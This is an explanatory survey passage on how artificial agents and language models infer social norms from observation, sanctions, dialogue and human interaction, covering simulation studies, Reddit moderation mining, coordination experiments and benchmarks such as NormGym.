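In the test environment, agents eat apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory and one of three visible roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". The researchers generated 68 candidate norms from a small vocabulary, using the forms described earlier for prohibitions and obligations. Some are sensible, such as a ban on taking an apple that has fewer than three others around it, or a duty for farmers to pay someone if they haven't for 20 steps. Others are odd, such as a ban on moving while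 facing east. Every candidate starts with a probability of 5%.

After each step, the learner updates its beliefs about a set of norms N:

P(N | actions so far) ∝ P(latest actions | state, history, N) × P(N | earlier actions).

To calculate the first factor, the learner works out what each of the other agents would do if that agent knew the norms N and planned to comply with them. The learner then applies the noisily rational model with β set to 1, so actions that break a norm in N become less likely but not impossible.

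Assuming that the others already know the norms means the learner doesn't have to infer what every other agent believes about the norms before it can interpret what any of them did. The assumption is reasonable when a newcomer joins long-standing members, but false in a group of newcomers.

Another difficulty is that 68 candidate norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, too many for the learner to update. It therefore uses a mean-field approximation, in which it keeps a separate probability for each norm and updates it as if that norm were the only one in force.

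Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent next to an apple in someone else's territory would take it 60% of the time if no norm forbade this, and 5% of the time if one did. Each time an agent leaves such an apple alone, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4. Seven such occasions raise its probability from 5% to about 96%, even if each involves a different agent.

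The disadvantage of the approximation is that it can count one piece of evidence in full towards several overlapping norms. If the carpet is red, every detour supports both "never step on the carpet" and "never step on anything red". A learner that treats each norm separately ends up believing both, whereas one that compared whole sets of norms would recognise that the first rule explains the detours without the second.

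### What the newcomer learned in 300 steps

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. It counted a norm as learned once the norm's probability reached 95%. Precision is the share of learned norms that were real, and recall is the share of real norms that the newcomer learned. The figures are averages over 13 runs.

| Norms in force | After 75 steps: precision / recall | After 300 steps: precision / recall |
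|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% / 9% | 6% / 57% |
| 3 | 24% / 37% | 18% / 83% |
| 5 | 47% / 25% | 32% / 83% |

With five norms in force, the newcomer usually found four of them in a short time, but it also inferred about nine norms that didn't exist. It inferred about as many false norms when only one norm was in force, so precision was much lower in that case. Longer observation reduced precision because the newcomer kept adding false norms along with the real ones.

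Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan identified two causes. First, candidate rules overlapped. If cleaners must act once the river is more than 30% dirty, they also act whenever it is more than 40% dirty, so the newcomer learned both rules. Second, some situations hardly ever arose. The agents never let the river get more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer wrongly concluded that nobody may move when it is that dirty.

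The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers were obliged to pay their cleaner, but they had to chase him to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 40%, because it took these failures as evidence that the obligation didn't exist. A better learner would account for how difficult it was to comply. People, for example, still think that someone who arrives late was obliged to be on time, especially if they saw him running to get there.

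False beliefs about norms matter less when acting on them causes little trouble. A robot that needlessly avoids a corner of the library loses a few seconds, but one that believes in a false obligation might interrupt visitors or try to pay them.

### Newcomers learning from newcomers

Norms also have to persist when members leave. The researchers tested this with six agents, two in each role, with limited, overlapping lifespans. At first, three of the agents knew the norms. Whenever an agent died, one that knew none of the norms took its place. The ban on taking apples from sparse patches persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps.

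The obligations died out, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Everyone had to respect the ban on apples, so a new agent could learn it from five others, but a new cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The agents also handled uncertainty by drawing a new sample of norms to follow every ten steps, so they could abandon a duty halfway through. Each abandoned duty gave the next generation less to learn from. A group can therefore lose a norm even if every member is willing to follow it.

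In a final experiment, three agents started without any norms and treated each other as experts. When an agent tried out a norm, the others took this as evidence that the norm existed and became more likely to follow it. By 300 steps, the agents had converged on shared norms without anyone enforcing them.

Many of these norms were useless. The ban on moving while facing east apparently emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. The agents' belief in it was baseless at first but became true once they all complied. If a library bought several robots that learned this way, they might likewise convince each other of a rule that no visitor had ever followed. To prevent this, designers could stop the robots from treating each other's behaviour as evidence, at least until they had learned the visitors' norms.

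### Trial and error with sanctions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of these experiments, partly because designers can often make compliance one of a machine's goals. Another line of research starts with agents that have no concept of a norm and learn from punishment by trial and error.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how artificial agents learn to enforce and obey food taboos. In their simulation, eight agents collect berries worth four points each. One kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only one point per berry. This delay makes it very hard to work out which berry was poisonous.

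A taboo can help because punishment comes sooner than the poisoning. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents see it change colour. Any of them can then hit it with a "punishing beam". The offender loses 35 points and the punisher gains 15. An agent that punishes an innocent one loses 20 points.

In an earlier preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a taboo. When there was a taboo, they became better at punishing offenders before they began to eat fewer forbidden berries. Until punishment is reliable, an agent has little reason to comply and little evidence of what the rule is.

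These agents did only part of norm mining, because the environment marked offenders for them. The agents had to learn what the mark meant and which berries led to it, but never had to work out what their group disapproved of.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed this help in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that predicts from another agent's current appearance whether the group would punish it. The classifier learns from a public record of every occasion when one agent was able to punish another. Punishing counts as disapproval, and not punishing counts as approval. Agents receive a bonus for punishing when their classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for punishing when it doesn't.

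In one of the two games, berries grow faster the more common their colour is, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour and earned more than groups without it. But some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred, because the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment arises early on.

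The method also has trouble once the group follows a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's rewards rose sharply and then fell. They couldn't establish why. Perhaps once nobody misbehaves, the classifier gets no more examples of misbehaviour and stops recognising what to punish. The early mining algorithms had the same weakness, since they deleted norms that people had stopped breaking. Learning from compliance or freezing the classifier avoids this problem, but a frozen classifier can't adapt if the norm later changes.

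Comparing 300 steps with 50 million is partly unfair. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer starts with 68 ready-made candidate norms, an accurate model of its environment and a full view of what everyone does. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues start with raw pixels and have to learn how to move around. They also have no established norm to discover, so they have to create one together. It is fairer to conclude that observers can learn norms quickly if they already know what a norm might look like.

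Vinitsky and colleagues' agents know in advance which events count as sanctions, but human newcomers have to learn this, because communities also have rules about punishing. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls these rules metanorms and notes that they vary substantially across societies. A robot that had learned to watch for scolding might see none in a library where people consider it rude to correct strangers, and wrongly conclude that everything is allowed.

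### Why groups enforce pointless rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that a learner would be mistaken to give rules without a purpose a low prior probability. They introduced the term "silly rules" for such rules, and they expect nearly every society to have many.

The main example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and they keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A system that tried to infer the purpose of this work might keep only the steps that make an arrow fly. But one man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest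 of the village. The way people react to him shows that these customs are norms.

In this theory, silly rules help members judge whether their group still enforces its rules. In the model, some members punish every violation they witness and the others never punish. Potential offenders obey a rule only when a punisher is present. If the rule is important, the person it protects gains one point when the offender obeys and loses one when he doesn't. Nobody gains or loses points from a silly rule. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, but nobody knows exactly how many there are.

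Suppose a new member thinks that 60% of the others are punishers, but her estimate carries only as much weight as two observations. If her first interaction is one in which she could lose a point, and the other person is not a punisher, her estimate drops to 40% and she may leave a good group. If nine out of ten interactions involve silly rules, she sees ten people's behaviour for each interaction in which she could lose a point, so a single bad experience matters less.

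The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In one scenario, 60% of members were punishers, but everyone was unsure of this. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules and enforcement was a small burden, about three quarters of the groups survived the full period, with an average of 50 members. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which benefited their members because they were better off outside the group.

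Silly rules are not always useful, though. When members already knew roughly how many punishers there were, the extra rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them shrank as enforcement took more resources.

The model assumes that people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. For example, someone in the model who complains about your hat would always step in if a thief took your bag. In real groups the connection could be weak, and you could then learn little from the silly rules about whether members are safe. The model also assumes that everyone knows the rules from the start, so it explains why newcomers should expect silly rules but not how they can learn them.

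Köster and colleagues offer another explanation, that silly rules give agents practice at punishing. Punishing takes much the same skill whatever the rule, so a second taboo gives agents more opportunities to learn that skill. In the 2020 preprint, adding a taboo on a harmless berry led agents to eat less poison throughout training. But the group's total reward was higher only in the middle stages, since punishing agents for eating harmless berries is wasteful.

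Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that silly rules can vary arbitrarily between communities, whereas important rules tend to differ only when circumstances do. A robot that moves to another library should therefore be quicker to doubt the carpet rule than the rule against blocking the fire exit. If it can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. It can't reliably tell the two kinds apart by how strongly people enforce them, because groups may enforce both equally. Silly rules also make good test items because their content is hard to guess, and Wynn and colleagues built their tests of language models around them.

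### When not everyone shares the norm

All of this evidence is misleading if a norm binds only some people. Suppose regular visitors have a norm against crossing the carpet but tourists don't. The robot sees six regulars walk around the carpet and three tourists cross it. With the numbers from the first example, the probability of a norm for everyone falls from 10% to about 0.5%, and the robot concludes that it is allowed to cross.

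The robot does better if its hypothesis space includes a norm for regulars only. If that norm has a prior of 2%, taken from the "no norm" hypothesis, the same nine observations raise it to about 52%. But the robot has to be able to tell regulars from tourists, and somebody has to have thought of the distinction. Adding every possible subgroup doesn't solve the problem, because with enough subgroups, one will always happen to contain just the people who went round, such as visitors with umbrellas.

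Roles are the easiest kind of subgroup to handle when they are visible, as in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's environment. When rules differ by role, the evidence for each rule comes from fewer people, so learning is slower. A robot also has to know its own role. Librarians may cross the carpet when they reshelve books, but a robot that carries books could count as staff, a visitor or equipment. If the library has never had a robot, watching people will not settle this, and the robot would have to ask.

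Contested norms are harder to infer, because the learner assumes that the group either has the norm or doesn't. With the same numbers as before, if 80 out of 100 different visitors go round the carpet, the robot assigns a 96% probability to there being a norm. If 75 go round, the probability is about 1 in 100,000. Yet the two libraries are almost the same, and in both a robot that crosses the carpet would annoy a lot of people. A posterior of 50% means that the two options are equally likely, not that the community is divided. To represent disagreement, a learner would have to estimate what share of people accept the norm, and preferably who they are.

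Norms also change, and the longer a norm has lasted, the more observations the robot needs to detect that it has gone. Suppose the robot has seen 50 visitors avoid the carpet, and then the norm disappears and half of visitors cross. The robot's estimated probability of a norm takes about 36 more visitors to fall back to 50%. After 500 visitors, it would take about 380. Giving less weight to old observations would help, but the robot would then be quicker to forget norms that rarely come up.

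*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that are slow to discard outdated norms may perpetuate them. It gives the example of systems trained on children's stories, which may contain parenting norms that have gone out of fashion. The danger is greater with learners that assume shared norms, because they treat compliance as evidence that a norm exists. A robot that still walks round the carpet would help convince the next newcomer that the rule is in force.

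## Learning norms from conversations and from people interacting with AI

Most of the methods so far need a designer to supply the candidate norms. A language model, which learns from text to predict the next word, removes this need because its candidates are sentences. It can handle "no wheels on the carpet before noon" as easily as "never step on the carpet", without anyone first defining wheels or noon.

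The same model can also judge whether a proposed norm fits what people said or did. It then provides the hypothesis space, the behaviour model and the scoring procedure, and only the observations come from the community. The drawback is that a norm it proposes may come from its training rather than from the people it is observing.

### What moderators remove from Reddit

*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier study in which people did much of this work by hand. It covers Reddit, a website with over a million discussion communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators remove unacceptable comments, but about half of the subreddits have no written rules. The removals are a large record of sanctions from which a norm miner can try to infer the unwritten rules.

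The researchers copied comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. After ten months they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. They then took four steps:

1. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to distinguish removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up.
2. They ran all 100 classifiers on all the removed comments, to estimate what each subreddit's moderators would have done with a comment that somebody had posted elsewhere.
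3. They grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree.
4. They sorted the comments that each group would remove into ten topics. Three people then read typical comments from each topic and wrote down which norm these broke.

The second step makes very different communities comparable. Removed comments from a basketball forum are mostly about basketball, so comparing them directly with those from a science forum would reveal little about either forum's norms.

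The researchers found eight norms that applied almost everywhere. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) explains that they drew these norms from comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would remove. The norms include bans on personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse, and criticising moderators. Other norms applied only in some groups of subreddits, such as a ban on comments that only say thank you. The science forum r/AskScience had its own norm against explaining new discoveries with high-school science.

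A removal shows only what the moderators disapprove of, as the ban on criticising moderators illustrates. The members may share their view or resent it. The classifiers also made many mistakes, with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71%. Requiring 85 classifiers to agree should filter out many individual errors, but not errors they share, such as reacting to the same swear words.

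Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find "passive norms", which nobody breaks, and that moderators don't see every comment. Moderators appear to miss most violations. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), they removed only one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. At the 2016 rate, the fact that a comment stays up is very weak evidence that it is acceptable. If moderators remove 5% of the comments that break a rule, each such comment they leave up multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95, so it would take 14 of them to halve the odds.

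Researchers have since used language models on this kind of problem. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) is about extracting hidden moderation criteria from Reddit communities. According to the subtitle of *VASTU* (2026), language models "struggle to recognize online community values".

### Norms from dialogue

Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NormSAGE*, had a language model write the norms itself. They gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, excerpts from television series, negotiations, a documentary, and Chinese phone calls and text messages. Each excerpt was five lines long. The system processes it in four steps:

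1. Propose norms. GPT-3 receives the excerpt and a question about which norms it reflects. An enhanced version of the system also tells GPT-3 what form a norm should take or which cultural topics to consider.
2. Check that they are correct. GPT-3 answers whether each candidate is a "correct/acceptable social norm". The system calculates P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the probabilities that GPT-3 gives the two answers, and drops the candidate if the result is below 0.7.
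3. Check that they are relevant. GPT-3 classifies the conversation as following the norm, contradicting it or having nothing to do with it. The system drops the candidate if the first two answers have a combined probability below 0.6.
4. Remove duplicates. The system drops candidates that are nearly identical to norms it has already collected.

A contradiction counts as relevant because breaking a norm can reveal it. In an excerpt from the British sitcom *Citizen Khan*, Mr Khan refuses to accept that something is already booked and demands to see the manager. From this, the system derived the norm that people should listen to others and let them speak, and classified Mr Khan's behaviour as a violation.

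Human raters compared the norms that different systems found in 100 excerpts, and could choose more than one system as best. They chose GPT-3 without the checks for 26% of the excerpts, the system with the checks for 51%, and the enhanced version for 70%. The checks seem to help considerably.

The checks would probably help more if the model doing them were not the one that wrote the norms. Fung and colleagues tested the correctness check on 100 proposed norms, half of which people had judged incorrect. GPT-3 classified 81% of them correctly, and T0pp, a model one sixteenth its size, classified 82%. T0pp was clearly better at ranking correct norms above incorrect ones, scoring 92% on the standard measure, compared with 85% for GPT-3. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 tended to accept norms it had written itself.

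A more basic problem is that the correctness check compares a candidate with GPT-3's general knowledge of norms. This is a reasonable way to remove nonsense, but it could also remove a rule that only one community has. If the carpet rule wasn't in the model's training data, the model might well reject it as incorrect, even though everyone in the library follows it.

The system collected over 20,500 norms, about 1,250 of them specific to a culture. To test these, the researchers hid the names of the cultures in pairs of contradictory norms and asked people who knew both cultures which norm belonged to which. Participants were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But people would recognise a stereotype just as easily, and many of the conversations came from comedies. For example, the norm that a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet until their wedding day came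 from *Citizen Khan*. Fung and colleagues warn that people might view some of the norms as stereotypical.

It is therefore hard to tell how much such a system learns from the conversations and how much it already knew. Wynn and colleagues avoid this problem by testing language models on invented norms.

### Inferring a principle from a bargaining game

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) had a language model infer how a group wants its members to act, and then act that way itself. They present this as an alternative to Constitutional AI, in which developers write the assistant's principles. Their assistant's only fixed principle is to find out the group's norms or preferences and follow them.

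They tested the idea in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

All the players were copies of GPT-4. The simulated users shared an instruction such as "be selfish when making offers", which the assistant couldn't see. In each round, the users played eight games with each other and two with the assistant. Another copy of GPT-4 then read the records and wrote a new policy for the assistant. During the games, the assistant saw only this policy, so the policy had to contain everything it had learned. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times, with five rounds per run.

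Selfish users offered nothing and altruistic users offered everything. After the assistant revised its policy once, its offers closely matched theirs. This was an easy test, because the users' behaviour had no random variation and a few games were enough to reveal the pattern.

The researchers also mixed selfish and altruistic users. When 80% of the users were selfish, the assistant learned a selfish policy in about 80% of the runs and an altruistic one in the rest. The split across runs matched the split among users, but in any single run the assistant adopted one side's policy and had no record that the group was divided. Fränken and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to learn several policies at once.

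The learned policies did not generalise well. An assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars made much more generous offers when dividing grams of medicine. The researchers had arbitrarily given it an altruistic default, and it largely reverted to this when the currency was unfamiliar. The change probably did not reflect a moral judgement that medicine should be shared more generously than money, because much larger sums than the assistant had seen before had a similar effect.

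Learning was also slower when users' tone didn't fit their offers. When altruistic users were rude, the assistant's offers moved towards theirs but didn't fully match them within five rounds. Real communities often have such mismatches, such as when friends insult each other affectionately.

The experiment shows that a language model can summarise a simple policy, but it provides little evidence about norms. The published results don't show whether the simulated users expected each other to be selfish or were merely selfish themselves. The game does include a sanction, since a player who rejects a stingy offer gives up money to punish the proposer. Fränken and colleagues recorded these rejections but left analysing them for later work.

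### Who goes first at a crossing

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied real people in a situation with no time to talk. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. The players can speed up or slow down but can't steer.

Each player starts a round with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 points are gone. The first to cross gets another 50. If the players collide, they lose all their points for the round, and the pedestrian scores minus 150 and the car minus 100. A pair can therefore earn at most 150 points, when one goes ahead, the other gives way and neither needs to change speed. The worst combined score is minus 250, after a collision.

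The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people, who didn't know whom they were playing. They separated out the collisions and sorted the other rounds by the pair's joint score. By comparing good rounds with bad ones, they arrived at three principles:

- Outcome predictability. It should become clear early on who will go first. A neural network estimates the probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first or they collide. The researchers then calculate the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and about 1.6 when all three are equally likely. They add this up over the round. A total below 5.27 was typical of good rounds.
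- Value alignment. One player should press ahead while the other gives way. The researchers give each player an angle between 0° for selfish and 90° for altruistic, and in good rounds the two angles add up to about 90°.
- Advantage awareness. The player who is closer or faster at the start should go first. The car should also be more assertive than the pedestrian, because a collision costs it less.

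The measurements capture less than the names of the principles suggest. The researchers calculate the angles entirely from the two players' current and past speeds, so a player who slows down because she is distracted looks altruistic. Two players who both keep to the average speed get 45° each, which adds up to the ideal 90° even if they are about to collide. The third principle has no comparable measure and consists of rules of thumb.

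Whether these principles are norms is also debatable. The researchers selected for high scores, so the principles describe what worked in this game. They didn't ask what the players expected of each other or look for signs of disapproval.

### Testing the three principles

Yang and colleagues first tested five small, fast language models on 6,924 moments from the recorded rounds. A model took over from one player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. When the prompt only described the game, three of the models raised the estimated risk of a collision without becoming more likely to go first. When the prompt included the three principles, the same three models had a lower estimated collision risk than the human players and were about as likely to go first.

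Live play was the more important test. Language models respond too slowly for rounds that last about six seconds, so the researchers trained small neural networks to copy the decisions of one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They made four versions, one for each prompt, and 24 new participants played 18 rounds against each. The participants believed the arrangements were the same as in the first experiment.

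The version with the three principles had a joint score nearly four times that of the version with the plain prompt and 43% higher than that of human pairs. The table gives approximate scores per round, calculated from the published percentages and individual scores.

| Opponent | Human player's score | Opponent's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with plain prompt | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| AI told to predict the other player first | 32 | 47 | 79 |
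| Another human | 42 | 42 | 83 |
| AI told to be risk-averse | 60 | 46 | 106 |
| AI with the three principles | 68 | 51 | 119 |

People scored 26 points more against the AI with the three principles than against another human, while the AI scored only 9 or 10 points more than a human opponent.

"Nearly four times" makes the improvement sound larger than it is, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If every player received 50 extra points in every round, nobody would have a reason to play differently, but the ratio would fall to about 1.7. The lead over human pairs is easier to interpret as a difference of 36 points, which is what avoiding about ten collisions in every hundred rounds would produce.

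Telling the AI to be risk-averse raised the joint score by about 76 points over the plain prompt, and the three principles added about 13 more. The prompt with the principles also included the entropy and the angles at each moment, which the other prompts lacked, so its advantage may come partly from this extra information.

The comparison with human pairs has another problem. The researchers paid participants in the first experiment according to how their total score ranked against the others', so helping an opponent could lower a player's own pay. The AI had instructions to coordinate, so its higher joint score isn't surprising.

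The researchers also trained networks to imitate the human players directly, and none did as well as the version with the three principles. A network trained only on the best rounds did worse than networks trained on a wider range, possibly because it never saw how to recover from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination, but their evidence supports this only for small networks in this game.

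The researchers also used the principles as extra rewards in reinforcement learning, and the resulting agent did about as well as the version based on the language model, so the benefit doesn't depend on prompting. But every test used the same crossing game. The researchers hope their approach will extend to delivery robots and other settings.

The third principle could even be harmful on a real street. In the game, the pedestrian should be more cautious because the pedestrian loses 150 points in a collision instead of 100. Real pedestrians also have more to lose than drivers, but at many crossings the norm is for cars to give way. A self-driving car that followed the game's principle would be more assertive towards the people it could hurt most.

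### When people know that an AI is learning

The participants in the crossing game had no reason to teach their opponent anything. Someone who knows a robot is learning from her may choose her actions partly for their effect on the robot, and the robot should take this into account.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe it as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward,

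R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ).

Only the person knows θ, the parameters that determine what is rewarding. The robot starts with a prior over θ and is judged by those same parameters, so it has a reason to learn what the person wants. She has a reason to make this clear, even if her own actions become less efficient. In the standard inverse problem, by contrast, the person acts as if nobody were watching.

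These games are hard to solve because the person's best action depends on what the robot will infer from it. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), the earlier solution method had to search a space that grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. The paper's method makes the problem exponentially smaller by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. In the larger games this made solvable, the simulated human taught the robot, and the robot achieved more for the human by interpreting the actions as teaching.

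In the smaller library, crossing the carpet takes 4 steps and going along the windows takes 6. Suppose a third route, through the reading room, takes 7. The robot is unsure whether visitors go along the windows because of a carpet rule or because the view is worth 4 steps to them. If the librarian takes the window route, the noisily rational model with a β of 1 gives this a probability of 73% under the rule and 88% if she likes the view, so her walk slightly favours the view, which is the wrong explanation. She can teach the robot the rule by going through the reading room instead, which takes one more step. The probabilities are then 27% and 0.6%, and the odds of a carpet rule rise by a factor of about 46.

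But a robot that expects to be taught can misread people who aren't teaching. Suppose it assumes that anyone who knew of a carpet rule would demonstrate it by going through the reading room 95% of the time, and that someone who likes the view would take the window route 99% of the time. A visitor who knows the rule but hasn't noticed the robot follows it by walking along the windows as usual. The robot then divides the odds of a rule by about 20, because it assumes she would have demonstrated the rule if she knew of one. So it matters whether people know the robot is learning.

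The assumption that both players receive the same reward is also doubtful when the robot is learning norms. A librarian who wants people to stop eating at the desks might teach the robot that nobody may do it, although most visitors see nothing wrong with it. Her teaching would convey her personal normative belief, or the official rule, more clearly than her ordinary behaviour would, but the robot wouldn't learn the norm that people practise. She might also behave better than usual because the robot is watching.

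### AI habits in the record

An AI system that takes part in a community changes the behaviour from which it and others later learn. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, give the example of a traveller who tells a booking agent that she would accept a less convenient airport if it saved at least $100. The agent saves this as a default for future trips, and she keeps accepting it even when a shorter journey to the airport has become more important to her. Long and Chilton point out that repeated acceptance reinforces a default without showing that it is still appropriate. Their position paper has no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. A system that mined her bookings for norms would find a stable preference that the agent had partly created.

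AI agents can also develop norms among themselves. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated town whose inhabitants are language models with different personalities and preferences. A few are "norm entrepreneurs", who start with personal norms and try to persuade others to adopt them. Each agent keeps a database of norms and scores the importance of each one from 1 to 100.

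An agent that sees behaviour in conflict with its norms can start a conversation about it. Other agents look for norms in their conversations and in their thoughts about what they have observed. Before adopting a norm, an agent checks that the norm follows from the conversation or thought and that it doesn't duplicate or conflict with the agent's existing norms. From time to time, the agent merges several norms into a more general one.

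In every run, all the agents came to accept and follow some shared norms, and conflicts almost disappeared. One agent, a habitual smoker, gradually accepted a ban on smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of it. The agents established norms about what people ought to do more easily than norms about what people usually do.

The researchers built in the entrepreneurs and the instructions to look for norms, and the models were trained on human texts that discuss smoking bans, so the agents didn't invent these norms entirely on their own. The result is still a problem for norm mining, because a system mining norms from the town would find compliance, reminders and stated reasons. These are about the best evidence there is for a norm, but they wouldn't show that any human community had it.

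The problem is worse when people and AI agents appear in the same record. Suppose the library's visitors have no carpet norm, and half of them walk round the carpet out of personal taste. A new robot watches 20 visitors, 10 of whom go round, and then 80 trips by older robots, which all go round. With the numbers used earlier (a prior of 10%, and detour rates of 95% under a norm and 50% without one), the robot would be virtually certain that there is no norm if it counted only the visitors, but counting all 100 trips makes it virtually certain that there is one.

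Leaving out the robots' trips would correct this calculation, but it wouldn't be enough if visitors had started to follow the robots. To distinguish human norms from AI habits, a miner would need records of several things:

- Who acted. The record should show whether an action came from a person, an AI agent or a person who accepted an AI's suggestion. For AI agents, it should also include the model and its instructions. A thousand agents with the same model and instructions are more like one visitor seen a thousand times than like a thousand visitors.
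- What the AI suggested. Accepting an airport that the agent has already filled in is weaker evidence of a preference than choosing it from a list. The record should include the default, the alternatives and any changes the person made.
- Who reacted. Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data already had this problem, because moderators on Reddit can be people or bots and the researchers counted removals by both. If a bot removes comments that contain certain words, a miner may learn the bot's word list and mistake it for the community's norms.
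- What people knew. The robot needs to know whether people were aware that it was learning from them, since this affects whether it should interpret their actions as teaching.
- What happens without the AI. The best evidence comes from before the AI arrived or from similar places that don't use it. The operator of a booking agent could also withhold the default at random for a small share of trips and see whether people still choose the same airport.

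Long and Chilton suggest that agents ask from time to time whether an earlier choice should still apply. This works for one person's preferences, but one visitor to a library can't confirm a norm for everyone there.

Such records would also be intrusive. They would show what people did when they thought nobody was paying attention, and much of this information would be about visitors who never chose to use the robot.

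Even complete records can't always separate the two, because people can adopt a robot's habit as a norm. If library visitors get used to robots that never cross the carpet and begin to frown at people who do, staying off the carpet has become a human norm. Good records could show when and how the norm began, but it would be as real as any other.

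## Tests of whether language-model agents can learn an unknown norm

To test whether a language model can infer a norm, researchers need norms that can't have appeared in its training data. Otherwise, a model that keeps a robot off the library carpet may just be repeating what was written about libraries in that data.

Most older tests don't meet this condition. They ask, for example, what would be appropriate in an everyday situation, and Li and colleagues point out that a model could plausibly have learned the answers in training. Like Wynn and colleagues, they use invented norms instead. Both teams want to measure normative competence, which is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them and adjust one's own behaviour.

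A model can still comply with an invented norm by accident. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) generated group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy, and asked models to write the next message. To guard against accidental compliance, they also made a version of each chat without the messages that demonstrate the norm, and discarded the chat if Gemini 3 Pro Preview complied in that version anyway.

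Li and colleagues designed their test tasks so that the shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm. A planner that ignored the norms completed every task but broke the norm every time. Some of Wynn and colleagues' norms require made-up words, such as "plok" for "therefore", which no model would use by chance. But others require at least three paragraphs or the word "side", which a model might easily produce without having learned the norm. The three-paragraph norm had the highest compliance rate, at 66%.

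### Two hundred steps in a café

Li and colleagues' test, NormGym, takes place on a grid that represents a café. The café contains six to ten agents, including the newcomer, and each belongs to one of three groups, which the newcomer can recognise by shirt colour. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step it can move one square or wait. It gains 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm, so one violation cancels out the points from both goals.

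The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary and fall into four families.

| Family | Number of norms | What determines whether a move is allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where the agent goes | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when it moves | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Where the others are standing | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
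| Allocation | 11 | How agents share doors, seats and areas | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café and a list of everyone's positions. When any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears next to it for one step. One of the other agents ignores the norm so the newcomer can observe violations. The model chooses an action and writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is.

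The newcomer then uses this guess in six test runs, three in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen, such as a bank. Li and colleagues count a run as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without any violations. The table gives the percentage of joint successes. The figures for each family are from the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new layout |
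|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
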